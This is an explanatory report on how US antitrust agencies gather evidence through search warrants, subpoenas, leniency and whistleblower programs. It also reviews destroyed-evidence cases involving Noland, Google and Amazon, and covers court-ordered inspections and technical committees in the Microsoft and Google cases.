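The seized files often include confidential advice from the company's lawyers, and prosecutors who read it could damage their own case. The Division therefore has to keep privileged documents away from the staff and agents running the investigation. Usually a separate "filter team" of government lawyers and agents sorts the documents first.

Defense lawyers object that using a filter team lets the government decide what it may read. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit agreed in a case about a search of a Baltimore law firm, holding that a judge had wrongly let the filter team make decisions that belonged to the court. Two years later the Eleventh Circuit accepted a filter team, but in a case where the companies could review the documents first and a judge would settle any disagreement.

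#### Challenging a warrant

A company cannot petition to quash a warrant before the search, because it does not know the warrant exists. After the search, it can ask a court to return its property. If prosecutors bring charges, it can also ask the court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but judges often admit the evidence if the agents reasonably relied on the warrant. The company has a better chance if it can show that an agent knowingly or recklessly included a false statement in the affidavit, and that the judge would have had no grounds to approve the search without that statement.

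### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and 12 must agree before it can indict. It hears evidence from prosecutors in private, without a judge or defense lawyers present. Prosecutors also draft its subpoenas and decide which witnesses to call. For a long cartel investigation, the Division may ask the court for a new grand jury that sits for 18 months, and the court can extend that term by up to six months.

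Subpoenas are far more common than searches. *Responding to the Initiation of the Investigation* reports that the Division serves subpoenas in nearly every investigation, even when it also obtains a search warrant.

A company negotiates a document subpoena much as it would a civil investigative demand. It can postpone part of the production if the staff agree. The Justice Department told staff to put every postponement in writing so that they could still prosecute someone who used the extra time to destroy documents. The Division can also call the employee who gathered the documents to testify about how the company searched for them. The testimony sometimes reveals documents that the company withheld on doubtful claims of legal privilege.

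If the two sides cannot agree, the company can ask a judge to quash the subpoena, but it will usually lose. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge should reject a relevance objection if there is a reasonable possibility that the requested category of material contains relevant information. A company can still object that compliance would be too burdensome. Staff have sometimes responded by offering to search the company's files themselves, and two courts refused to quash subpoenas as oppressive after such an offer.

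#### Subpoenas with a one-day deadline

In an emergency, prosecutors can use a "forthwith" subpoena, which usually demands compliance within a day. The Justice Department told staff to reserve these for exceptional cases in which a witness might flee or someone might destroy or fabricate evidence, and to expect close scrutiny from judges.

A forthwith subpoena leaves less time for tampering than an ordinary one, but the company still chooses what to hand over. If agency staff believe a company has deliberately withheld documents, they can apply for a search warrant instead of giving it another chance to produce them. The warrant can be based on evidence of obstruction, even if the evidence of price fixing is still too weak to justify one.

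#### Why a company cannot refuse to incriminate itself

The rule that corporations cannot claim the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination comes from *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an antitrust case in which an officer of a tobacco company refused to give its papers to a grand jury.

*Braswell v. United States* (1988) closed a possible way around the rule. Randy Braswell, the president of two companies that he alone controlled, argued that by handing over their records he would personally confirm that the records existed and that he had them. The Court held, by five votes to four, that he kept the records on behalf of the companies and had to produce them in that role. But prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell himself had handed them over.

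An AI developer under criminal investigation therefore could not withhold its training logs on the ground that they would incriminate it. Its engineers could still refuse to explain the logs if a truthful answer might incriminate them personally. Prosecutors can offer a witness immunity to get that explanation. The Justice Department told staff to weigh how guilty the witness was against how much the testimony would help convict more important participants.

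#### What grand jury secrecy covers

With limited exceptions, jurors and prosecutors may not reveal what happens before a grand jury. Witnesses and companies that receive subpoenas may talk about it, and a public company might decide that it has to tell its investors. The secrecy protects informants and people who are never charged, but it does little to hide an investigation once subpoenas have gone out.

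### Leniency and the disadvantage of coming second

The Division started its leniency program in 1978 and revised it in 1993, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. Under the original policy, a company could not get leniency once an investigation had begun. Under the revised policy it can, if no other cartel member has already qualified and the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict the company. Division officials later said that applications had risen from about one a year to more than one a month.

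Only one company per cartel can qualify for leniency. It must admit the violation as a company, end its part in the cartel promptly, cooperate fully and, where possible, compensate the victims. A company that forced others to join, or that was clearly the leader, is generally ineligible. Since 2022 the company has also had to report the violation promptly after discovering it and improve its compliance program.

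A lawyer who suspects a client of price fixing can call the Division and ask for a "marker", which holds the company's place in line, often for about 30 days, while the company investigates. A rival that calls an hour later has to wait to see whether the first company qualifies. The Justice Department noted "dramatic differences" in the treatment of companies that applied very close together.

Suppose four companies fix the price of a component, and each sells $500 million worth at prices 10% too high. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the starting point for a company's fine is 20% of its affected sales, or $100 million here. The court then multiplies this by a range that reflects the company's conduct. In this example the range is 1.2 to 2.4, so the fine would be between $120 million and $240 million. The table assumes that the second company cooperates and gets 30% off the $120 million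 minimum.

| | First company, with leniency | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | None | $84 million |
| Employees who took part | Safe from prosecution if they confess and cooperate and the company reported before the Division knew of the cartel | The Division may prosecute the most culpable |
| Damages to customers | $50 million, if the company also helps the customers with their lawsuits | Up to $600 million, minus what the other members pay |

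Customers can normally collect three times their losses from any member of a cartel, including losses on the other members' sales. Under a 2004 law, a leniency applicant that cooperates with the customers owes only their actual losses on its own sales.

The second company gets less because the Division needs its evidence less. The gap also gives each cartel member a reason to confess first. If the Division treated the first two companies equally, each could safely wait to see whether anyone else confessed.

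Leniency does little if cartel members trust each other and do not expect to be caught. A confession also invites lawsuits from customers, so a company may prefer to leave the cartel quietly and hope nobody finds out. But the Justice Department observed that a search often starts a race for leniency, since each member then wonders what the agents found and who is already talking.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

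The Division began offering money for tips on July 8, 2025. According to the Justice Department (2025), a whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the criminal fine for a violation that affects the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. Farella Braun + Martel's *DOJ Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Partner*, a law firm's guide, puts the reward at 15–30% of fines over $1 million. The program covers antitrust crimes, related crimes such as concealing a cartel, and crimes that affect government purchasing or federal competition investigations. A whistleblower can receive a reward after a conviction or after an agreement that lets the company avoid conviction.

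The Postal Service is involved because it has long had the power to offer rewards, while no law lets the Division pay informants itself. A case's link to the mail can be slight. Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that in the first case that led to a reward, it was enough that participants had sent documents through the US mail.

That case concerned EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars. EBLOCK bought another platform in November 2020, found that the acquired platform was part of a bid-rigging scheme and failed to stop the scheme promptly. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine in return for a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors set charges aside if the company meets certain conditions, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*.

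The Division announced the $1 million reward on January 29, 2026. The amount was slightly more than $984,000, which is 30% of the fine. Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout* points out that the Division did not explain how it calculated the reward. The Division does not appear to have announced another antitrust reward since.

Whistleblowers cannot count on being paid. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for them, wants Congress to make antitrust rewards mandatory and enforceable in court, as they already are for some other crimes. Whistleblowers also have to wait until the company is fined, which can take years. On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate program for fraud whistleblowers that pays part of the reward earlier, when a tip leads to criminal charges.

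The Division nevertheless described a "frenzy" of potential whistleblowers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026). Even a modest number could affect leniency, because a company gets the best terms only if the Division has not already heard about the cartel from someone else. If an employee reports first, the company can lose automatic protection for its staff, although it may still qualify for leniency itself. Baker McKenzie expects this to intensify the race to report between companies and their own employees.

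### The auto parts searches

On February 23, 2010, FBI agents searched the Detroit-area offices of three Japanese auto parts makers, Yazaki, Denso and Tokai Rika. European and Japanese authorities inspected auto parts makers at about the same time. Coordination mattered because a company that learned of a search in Michigan could have warned its Tokyo offices within minutes.

Furukawa Electric, which was not one of the three, was the first company to plead guilty. In September 2011 it agreed to pay $200 million for fixing the prices of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that carry power and signals around a car. Yazaki and Denso followed in January 2012, with fines of $470 million and $78 million. Four Yazaki executives agreed to serve up to two years in prison. Tokai Rika agreed to pay $17.7 million later that year.

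The investigation spread from wire harnesses to dozens of other parts, including seat belts, bearings and spark plugs. More than 45 companies were eventually fined a total of more than $2.9 billion. Most of them had nothing to do with the three searches in Detroit. Many of the later cases probably began when companies revealed other cartels to reduce their own penalties. The Division encourages this through its "Amnesty Plus" policy, which gives a company leniency for a second cartel that it reports and a lower fine for the first.

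### Recent searches and charges

Searches do not always lead to criminal charges. In May 2024 the FBI searched the Atlanta headquarters of Cortland, a large apartment landlord, during an investigation of rental pricing software. The Justice Department closed the criminal investigation by the end of the year. In January 2025 it accused Cortland of antitrust violations in a civil case instead, and the company settled.

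The best-documented recent searches concern chips that connect processors to memory in servers, including AI servers. On January 13, 2026, agents from the FBI and the Postal Service's Office of Inspector General searched the Silicon Valley offices of Montage Technology, a Chinese company, according to Vasant's *US DOJ targets Chinese-owned Montage Technology in price-fixing probe* (2026). Agents also searched Renesas Electronics America in the same investigation, according to Vasant's *US DOJ investigating Renesas on suspicion of semiconductor price-fixing* (2026). The first of these reports appeared 13 days after the Montage search.

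The third company, Rambus, told investors on April 28 that it was responding to a grand jury subpoena, according to Vasant's *Rambus targeted in US DOJ criminal antitrust probe* (2026). CPM, a law firm looking for customers who might sue, says the three companies supply the entire world market for one type of these chips. The Postal Service's investigators are involved, which could mean the case began with a whistleblower hoping for a reward, but they also work on cases that began in other ways.

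South Korean prosecutors searched the three companies' local offices on July 15, according to *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas* (Hsiao, 2026). The American investigation had been in the news for months by then, so staff in those offices could have known about it. The next day, Montage told investors that no authority had charged any of its directors or employees, Reuters reported.

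American agents cannot use a US warrant to search an office abroad, so the Division depends on foreign authorities or on evidence it can reach from the United States. It can still charge foreign companies and people, and in May 2026 it revealed charges against four of the largest makers of shipping containers, including China International Marine Containers, and several executives. Authorities arrested one executive at an airport in France, according to Crowell & Moring's *Rough Seas for International Cartels* (2026).

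Much smaller domestic cases can also go to trial. A federal jury convicted Sioux Erosion Control, its vice president and another employee over a $100 million scheme to fix prices, rig bids and divide up contracts for erosion control products (Smoak, 2026, *Erosion Control Company and Employees Convicted in Criminal Antitrust Case*).

The Division does not appear to publish a count of its searches, so outsiders know mainly about those that companies disclose or journalists discover. It has sometimes given figures for grand jury investigations. At the end of September 2021 it had 146 open, which it described as the most in 30 years.

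## Withheld and destroyed evidence: what is lost without surprise

Outside a criminal search, a company still controls its records when it learns what the agency wants. Most companies then preserve them. But some people start deleting them, in one case within a day, and investigators may not find out for a year or more. Others keep the records but search them too narrowly, or mark ordinary business emails as confidential legal advice. The penalties can be severe, but they don't recover deleted messages, and the heaviest ones require proof of intent.

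### One day's warning

The best-documented example of what a warning can do is an FTC fraud case. In April 2019 the agency was secretly investigating James Noland, whose company, Success By Health, sold coffee products through a network of affiliates. The FTC later alleged that the company was a pyramid scheme. The agency had sent Wells Fargo a subpoena for financial records, and around May 15 the bank mistakenly told Noland about it.

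According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Noland* (2021), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Arizona, Noland invited a colleague the next day to install Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The company's other leaders soon used it too. On May 29 the FTC told Noland's lawyer that Noland and the company should stop destroying records, but the messages kept disappearing.

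The FTC sued in January 2020 and obtained a temporary restraining order without first notifying the defendants, which gave it some of the surprise of a raid. The order put a court-appointed receiver in charge of the business and required its leaders to hand over their phones and messages. The leaders kept their phones until August and deleted Signal the day before specialists copied the phones, and nobody could recover the messages.

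A gap in another message log exposed them. That fall, the FTC received 7,507 WhatsApp messages from the leadership group. Noland had exchanged about 14 messages a day with the group in early 2019, but only two of the 7,507 dated from after May 16, the day he switched to Signal. An anonymous affiliate had also given the FTC an email in which Noland suggested what supportive witnesses should say. In December 2020, Noland and a colleague testified that they had planned together to delete Signal.

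The defendants' lawyers asked 22 employees and affiliates for their copies of the messages, but the ten who answered had none to provide. The court granted an adverse inference, a presumption that the lost evidence would have hurt the side that destroyed it. *FTC v. Noland*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that the timing of the switch to Signal was the most decisive factor.

The FTC was lucky that Noland had previously used an app that kept his messages. If the group had always used disappearing messages, the log would have had no sudden gap.

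### Deletion before and after a search

A surprise search can itself warn people in other offices. When the FBI searched the American subsidiary of Denso, an auto parts maker, in February 2010, Kazuaki Fujitani was running the parent company's Toyota sales division. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Denso Corp. Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty*, when he learned of the search he deleted many emails and files, including communications with competitors about Toyota's request for quotes on heater control panels.

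Prosecutors charged Fujitani with obstruction four years later, in February 2014, as The Japan Times' *Ex-Denso exec to be jailed in U.S. over obstructing cartel probe* (2014) reported. He agreed to plead guilty and serve a year and a day in prison, when the maximum was 20 years.

In another auto parts case, the deletion began long before investigators closed in. According to Cooley's *Destruction of Evidence During Antitrust Investigation Leads to Stiff Sentence* (2017), Futoshi Higashida, who ran the American joint venture of the Japanese company Nishikawa Rubber, told staff to delete records of contacts with competitors and warned them that the US government could use the records as evidence.

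The conspiracy began by June 2008, according to the indictment, and continued until at least September 2012. That month, Higashida told someone to make sure no phone numbers or call records remained on his cellphone. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $7,500 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Auto Parts Industry Executive Pleads Guilty to Obstruction of Justice*. Even a surprise search in 2012 might have come four years too late for some records.

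Cartels have more trouble destroying evidence because their members have to communicate with each other. If one company deletes an email, a competitor may still have it, and phone records may survive too. Messages that never leave a company can more easily disappear without a trace.

### Google's chats in three courts

Google's chat system automatically deleted messages sent with "history off" after 24 hours, and generally kept those sent with "history on" for 30 days to 18 months. History off was the default for every one-on-one chat, according to a US Department of Justice motion. Google left employees to decide which chats to keep, even after it had a legal duty to preserve evidence.

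In a private antitrust case over Google's app store, the plaintiffs noticed in April 2021 that Google had produced strangely few chats. Google explained in October that its chats were deleted automatically, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023). After a hearing, Judge James Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve evidence. He imposed a "permissive" adverse inference, which allowed but did not require the jury to presume that the missing chats were unfavorable to Google. The jury found against Google in December 2023.

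The Justice Department learned of Google's daily deletion of chats late in its own case about the company's search engine. It complained in its reply brief that the deletion had gone on for nearly four years and stopped only just before the department requested sanctions. Google replied that the government should have discovered this sooner. That is a poor excuse for deleting the chats, but it raises the question of why investigators had not asked about chat settings at the start.

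Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*, he wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he imposed no sanctions because he could find Google liable without them. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) notes that he dealt with the lost chats in three pages of a 286-page decision.

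The third case concerned online advertising. Before trial, Judge Leonie Brinkema called Google's preservation policies "absolutely inappropriate and improper", Legal Dive reported. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* describes a government filing that listed surviving chats in which employees asked each other to turn history off before discussing sensitive subjects. In April 2025, Brinkema found Google liable on the evidence that remained. She did not sanction Google for its handling of evidence, but she criticized its "systematic disregard" of the rules on preserving it, in a passage quoted in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*.

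Google lost all three cases despite the missing chats, and only one judge punished it for deleting them. But the government lost some of its claims in the search and advertising cases, and nobody can know whether the deleted chats would have helped to prove them.

### Amazon's disappearing messages and privilege claims

In its monopolization case against Amazon, the FTC has to persuade a judge that deleted messages mattered without being able to read them. The case concerns rules that allegedly kept prices high across online stores. In a motion, the FTC (2024) alleged that top executives, including founder Jeff Bezos, had discussed sensitive business on Signal with disappearing messages turned on. They sometimes set messages to vanish in as little as ten seconds, according to an FTC brief quoted in *FTC accuses Amazon execs of using Signal to auto-delete messages, destroy evidence*, a blog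 post by Global Relay, which sells message archiving.

Amazon learned of the investigation in 2019. The FTC says the company then went more than 15 months without telling these executives to keep their Signal messages. In the FTC's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024), the agency added that the deletion had continued after Amazon received a preservation letter, a request for voluntary access to documents and a CID. ("Spoliation" is the legal term for losing or destroying evidence.)

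Amazon (2024) called the FTC's account misleading and said there was no evidence that staff had used Signal to discuss the practices at issue. In March 2026 it also said that Signal had never been its regular way of doing business, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026).

The FTC asked for the internal notices in which Amazon told employees what to preserve. Judge John Chun refused in July 2024 and told the agency to question an Amazon representative first (Law360, *Denying FTC's Motion to Compel Amazon Messages, Judge Instead Orders Deposition*, 2024). The FTC later asked him to presume that the lost chats concerned the anticompetitive nature of Amazon's rules (Koenig, *FTC Says Bezos, Amazon Execs Hid Evidence Via Signal App*, 2026). On April 29, 2026, Chun partly granted the FTC's request for sanctions (MLex, *US FTC partially wins bid for spoliation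 sanctions against Amazon*, 2026). He sealed the order, so the sanctions were not public.

The trial should start in late March 2027, more than seven years after Amazon learned of the investigation. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the date is in dispute.

#### Documents marked as legal advice

Chun also handled a consumer protection case in which the FTC accused Amazon of signing people up for its Prime subscription without their consent. This time most of the missing documents still existed, but Amazon had withheld them as privileged.

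*Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes a dispute over documents Amazon withheld as privileged. The investigation began in March 2021, and Amazon produced 29,998 documents before the FTC sued. In October 2022, one of Amazon's lawyers certified under penalty of perjury that the company's responses were complete and that its privilege logs gave the basis for withholding the rest. The FTC grew suspicious of log entries in which a company lawyer had received a document but apparently never replied. In January and April 2024, it asked Amazon to recheck its privilege claims. Amazon's outside lawyers answered that the FTC misunderstood how company lawyers give advice.

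About a year later, Amazon withdrew its privilege claims for 91% of the log and handed over 69,909 documents, more than twice as many as it had produced during the investigation. Most arrived just before or after the deadline for gathering evidence. In one document, an employee told a colleague to mark anything about accidental sign-ups as privileged. In another, an employee had added a lawyer to an email chain to make it look privileged. A company lawyer had also told staff to delete a presentation because it was sensitive and lacked a privilege marking, but a copy survived and contained no legal advice.

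Chun found Amazon's conduct "tantamount to bad faith". The FTC got 90 more days to gather evidence, and Chun (2025) granted its request for the costs of the extra work but otherwise only admonished Amazon and its lawyers. In July 2026 the court in the monopolization case ordered Amazon to give the FTC several more documents that the company had claimed were privileged, and said it needed to review its other privilege claims. Amazon may have made those claims before the 2025 reprimand, so the order does not prove that the reprimand failed.

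An inspector would still have had to set privileged documents aside. But after a search the government holds a copy of everything, so the company can't decide by itself which documents stay hidden.

### The 2024 preservation language

On January 26, 2024, the two agencies announced new wording for their preservation letters, second requests, voluntary access letters and compulsory process, according to Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies' Preservation Obligations* (2024). The new wording expressly covers collaboration tools and disappearing messages. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties' Preservation Obligations* gives Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples and says the change also applies to grand jury subpoenas.

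The agencies' requests had long covered such messages, so the wording created no new duty and mainly makes it harder for companies to claim ignorance later. Manish Kumar, a Division official, said that companies and their lawyers could no longer "feign ignorance", and warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction charges. In November 2024 the Division also added questions about disappearing messages to the guidance its prosecutors use to judge companies' compliance programs.

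A preservation letter cannot recover messages that were deleted before it arrived. Companies that have no reason to expect an investigation or lawsuit can usually let chats expire, unless other rules require them to keep the records.

### Penalties and how often they follow

Two federal obstruction statutes matter most. Section 1505 of the federal criminal code mentions the Antitrust Division's CIDs by name, and its more general wording protects proceedings before other agencies, such as the FTC. Section 1519 is broader because it also covers destroying records in anticipation of a federal investigation, so a person who deletes files before any demand arrives can still go to prison.

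| Legal basis | What the government or the other party must show | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1505 | Someone willfully withheld, destroyed or falsified material to avoid a Division CID, or corruptly obstructed a pending agency proceeding | Up to five years in prison |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Someone knowingly destroyed, altered or falsified a record to obstruct a federal investigation | Up to 20 years in prison |
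| Civil procedure Rule 37(e)(1) | A party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence, nothing can replace it, and the loss harmed the other side | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
| Civil procedure Rule 37(e)(2) | The same failure and loss, plus intent to deprive the other side of the evidence | Adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment |
| A court's inherent power | Bad faith, or conduct equivalent to it, during a lawsuit | Reprimand, costs or other sanctions |
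| Contempt of court | Someone disobeyed a court order | Fines or, in some cases, jail |

The two Rule 37 provisions, which the US District Court for the District of Delaware quotes in full, apply only in lawsuits, so an agency that never sues cannot use them. The intent requirement can also be hard to meet. In the FTC's 2024 case against the merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, four witnesses routinely deleted text messages. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the judge refused to draw an adverse inference because the FTC had not shown that Albertsons meant to deprive it of the messages. But the judge let the agency question the witnesses closely about the deletions and promised to be skeptical of claims about the texts.

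Neither agency appears to publish a count of obstruction charges or adverse inferences in its antitrust investigations. In the auto parts investigations, at least three of the 65 individuals charged were accused of obstruction, including a second executive indicted with Higashida. Among the civil cases, the Noland case and Google's app store case led to adverse inferences, and Amazon received an unknown sanction. The judges in the Albertsons, Google search and Google advertising cases imposed no sanctions. These are prominent disputes in which someone noticed the loss, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies destroy evidence or how often courts punish it.

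### What surprise adds

No one seems to have directly measured how much evidence European dawn raids secure that written demands would have missed. This would be difficult to measure, since authorities raid companies that they already have grounds to suspect, often because another cartel member has confessed. Comparing raided companies with others would therefore partly measure how strong the initial suspicion was. Counting the raids that ended in fines would have the same problem.

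A better study would trace the decisive documents in finished cases and check whether the company also produced them in response to a written request. Even then, a company might have produced a document only because it knew inspectors already had a copy. Undiscovered cartels would also be missing from the data.

Authorities also usually raid companies after finding some sign of a cartel, so raids help more with proof than with detection. In its investigation of tire makers, for example, the European Commission used software to search hundreds of thousands of company earnings calls for possible signals between competitors and cited the results to justify raids, according to Mayer Brown.

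American results don't settle the question either. The Division charged 47 companies as well as the 65 individuals in its auto parts investigations, and leniency and the threat of prison clearly helped. But the investigations also included surprise searches in the United States and abroad, so nobody can tell how many companies would have confessed if the Division had sent only subpoenas.

The Google cases are better evidence that written demands can be enough. The government proved two monopolization cases against Google without searching its offices, even though the company had deleted its chats for years. A large company needs documents to run its business, and thousands of employees hold copies, so destroying every copy is hard. In the US, a person who destroys evidence also risks up to 20 years in prison, while European competition fines fall on companies. Insiders can report a deletion,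 and leniency encourages cartel members to confess.

Defenders of written demands can also point to Europe's reforms. The European Commission is considering preservation orders because it worries that companies lose or destroy data despite its power to raid them. Britain introduced a duty to preserve relevant documents in 2025, and its competition authority now reminds companies of this duty when announcing a new investigation. In December 2025 the authority fined a company nearly £500,000 for failing to comply with a written demand, before opening a formal investigation. The FTC cannot impose a penalty that quickly when a company ignores a CID.

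But the successful cases are a biased sample, because if a company deletes the only proof and leaves no gap, the agency may close its investigation and nobody will count it as a failure. Noland moved his conversations out of reach in one day, and the FTC took more than a year to notice. Fujitani kept deleting for weeks despite the risk of prison. Adverse inferences can help the government win a lawsuit, but they cannot recover names, dates or figures from the missing record.

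Surprise probably adds most when a few people hold the only evidence and can delete it quickly. It adds less when many departments use the same records and outside companies have copies. Even then, the agency has to ask about message settings and secure the outside copies early, because automatic deletion continues while the lawyers negotiate.

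## On-site access under settlements and court decrees

Antitrust officials can inspect a company's offices and computer systems after a civil case ends if the settlement or the court's judgment allows it. The Justice Department routinely puts an inspection clause in its civil antitrust settlements, including merger settlements, and asks for one when it wins at trial. In technically difficult cases, a court may also appoint outside experts who can read the company's source code and question its engineers for years.

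The Fourth Amendment does not bar these inspections, because the company has either consented to them in a settlement or been ordered by a judge to allow them after losing at trial. If the company still refuses, officials cannot force their way in, but they can ask the judge to hold it in contempt.

### The inspection clause

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the Google search case includes a typical inspection clause, which gives officials "access during Google's office hours to inspect and copy" the company's records.

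An official authorized by the head of the Antitrust Division, or by the attorney general of a state that joined the case, must first send a written request and give reasonable notice. Officials can then inspect Google's books, accounts, data and documents, or require Google to send electronic copies. They can also interview officers, employees and agents, who may bring their own lawyers and ask for a convenient time. Google may not interfere with the interviews. Officials can also require written reports or answers to questions under oath.

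These powers cover only matters in the judgment, and Google can still withhold privileged documents. Google can also mark trade secrets as confidential, and the government must then normally give five business days' notice before disclosing them in a legal proceeding. If the government rejects Google's objection to a public release, it must give ten business days' notice.

Google (2025) argued that the government's proposal for unlimited reports, interviews and document requests was unreasonable, and that its rules on keeping documents were too broad. Judge Amit Mehta set no limit on the number of requests. He also made a compliance officer inside Google responsible for keeping all documents related to the judgment, which was a sensible precaution because Google had for years let its chats be deleted automatically.

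The government's first reported use of the clause was a modest one, to obtain a copy of a recent agreement between Google and another company and check whether the terms were allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026).

FTC orders contain a similar clause. It typically lets the FTC inspect the company's facilities and records on five days' notice, with the company's lawyers present and the company paying for copies. The FTC can accept a settlement without going to a judge, whereas a court must find that a Justice Department consent decree is in the public interest. A company that violates an FTC order risks civil penalties, which can build up daily if the violation continues.

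### Monitors and technical committees

An inspection clause is less useful if officials don't know what to ask for or can't understand what they find. The agencies therefore sometimes require a monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is keeping its promises. After a merger settlement, for example, a monitor might check that the company is still supplying parts to a business it had to sell. The agency usually chooses or approves the monitor and receives the monitor's reports, while the company pays.

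Google must also appoint an antitrust monitor in its advertising case, though it can keep the ad tech business, according to a September report (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*).

Monitoring can be weak if the monitor relies on information from the company. Under a 2012 FTC privacy order, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls every two years. PwC found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their permission. Critics said the assessments relied too heavily on Facebook's own statements.

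A technical committee is a group of expert monitors with its own staff, so it can better check such statements. Courts have ordered technical committees in two major software cases.

| | Microsoft committee | Google committee |
|---|---|---|
| Date of judgment | November 2002 | December 2025 |
| Members | Three | Five |
| Who chose them | The government side and Microsoft chose one each, and those two chose the third | The Justice Department, a group of states and Google chose one each, and those three chose the other two |
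| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
| Access | Source code, internal documents, employees and software before release | Source code and algorithms, employees, and any document, system, equipment or building open to Google's staff |
| Who receives its reports | The government side | The government side, every three months at first and later every six |
| Duration | Planned for five years, but parts of the judgment ran until 2011 | Six years from February 2026, unless the court changes this |

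### Microsoft: checking documents against the software

Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The judgment required it to disclose the technology that other companies' servers needed to work with Windows computers. To do this, Microsoft had to write accurate technical documentation for rivals, and only people who understood the software could check that documentation.

*Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how Google's committee should operate, reports that the original plan allowed nine months for the documentation, but the work took years. Engineers who understood the technology had left Microsoft, and the company's internal records were too poor to make up for the lost knowledge.

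The committee and its staff had grown to 40 people by 2006, with offices in Palo Alto, California, and in Bellevue, Washington, near Microsoft's own. Its engineers read source code, interviewed employees and installed software in data centers to monitor traffic. They also built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before Microsoft released them.

A project called Troika, launched in 2005, compared Microsoft's documentation with the data that Windows computers and servers actually exchanged. Microsoft later admitted to the judge that it had badly underestimated how difficult and expensive the work would be. Over the years, reviewers identified thousands of faults in the documentation. The committee wrote some of the missing material itself, and Microsoft adopted parts of it unchanged.

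This is probably the best American example of monitoring that uncovered a company's failure to obey a court order. An official with only an inspection clause could have asked for the documentation and received a large amount of it. The committee could tell that the documentation was wrong because it had an independent record of how the software behaved.

The court responded mainly by giving Microsoft more time and extending parts of the judgment. Microsoft's documentation staff grew from ten people to 800 by late 2008, although Arnao and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel European case also pushed the company to do more.

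The proposal's praise for the committee deserves some caution because some contributors have a commercial interest in close supervision of Google. They include employees of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, and adMarketplace, an advertising company. A committee can also find faults without restoring competition. Rivals that needed complete documentation in 2002 were still waiting for parts of it years later, and some may have given up by then.

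### Google: a slow start

The search judgment requires Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and advertisements. The technical committee helps decide who qualifies and how to protect users' privacy, and it investigates complaints. It must tell the government immediately if it suspects that Google is violating the judgment or trying to get around it.

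The judgment protects the committee's independence. Members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before their appointment, and cannot work for either for a year after leaving, unless the court makes an exception. If Google thinks a bill is unreasonable, it must pay the disputed amount into escrow and prove its case to the judge, so it cannot stop an inquiry by withholding money. Google and its rivals cannot use the committee's reports in other lawsuits, and members cannot comment publicly on their work.

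The court appointed the first three members in January 2026, but they could not start until late March because the two sides spent two months negotiating their contracts. PYMNTS reported that the government wanted full-time members, paid like senior Silicon Valley executives. Google, which has to pay them, disagreed about the workload and the salaries.

The committee's chair is Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive chosen by the Justice Department. The states chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose John Abowd, a Cornell economist. The last two members joined in May, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. They are Dirk Bergemann, who teaches economics and computer science at Yale, and CJ Saretto, the chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom.

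Google's early cooperation was mixed, by the government's account. On April 27 the committee used its powers to demand documents about Google's existing agreements to supply search results and ads. Google handed over a first batch four days later, much faster than companies usually answer a civil investigative demand. But the government had relayed a simpler request on April 2, for information about data security and an interview with a knowledgeable employee, and more than a month later Google had provided neither.

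Access to source code also required a separate confidentiality agreement. Google sent its first draft in mid-April, more than four months after the judgment, and the two sides had not signed an agreement by early May. A right to see source code is of little use until the parties agree on who may see it and under what conditions.

The committee also needs information from Google's rivals, who may not want Google to read it. Google asked for all the outside material the committee considered in making a recommendation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29, Mehta generally limited Google to material the committee had relied on for the important parts of its recommendation, since broader access might discourage companies from speaking openly. May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta was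 more sympathetic to Google in June, when he said it deserved more information about the committee itself.

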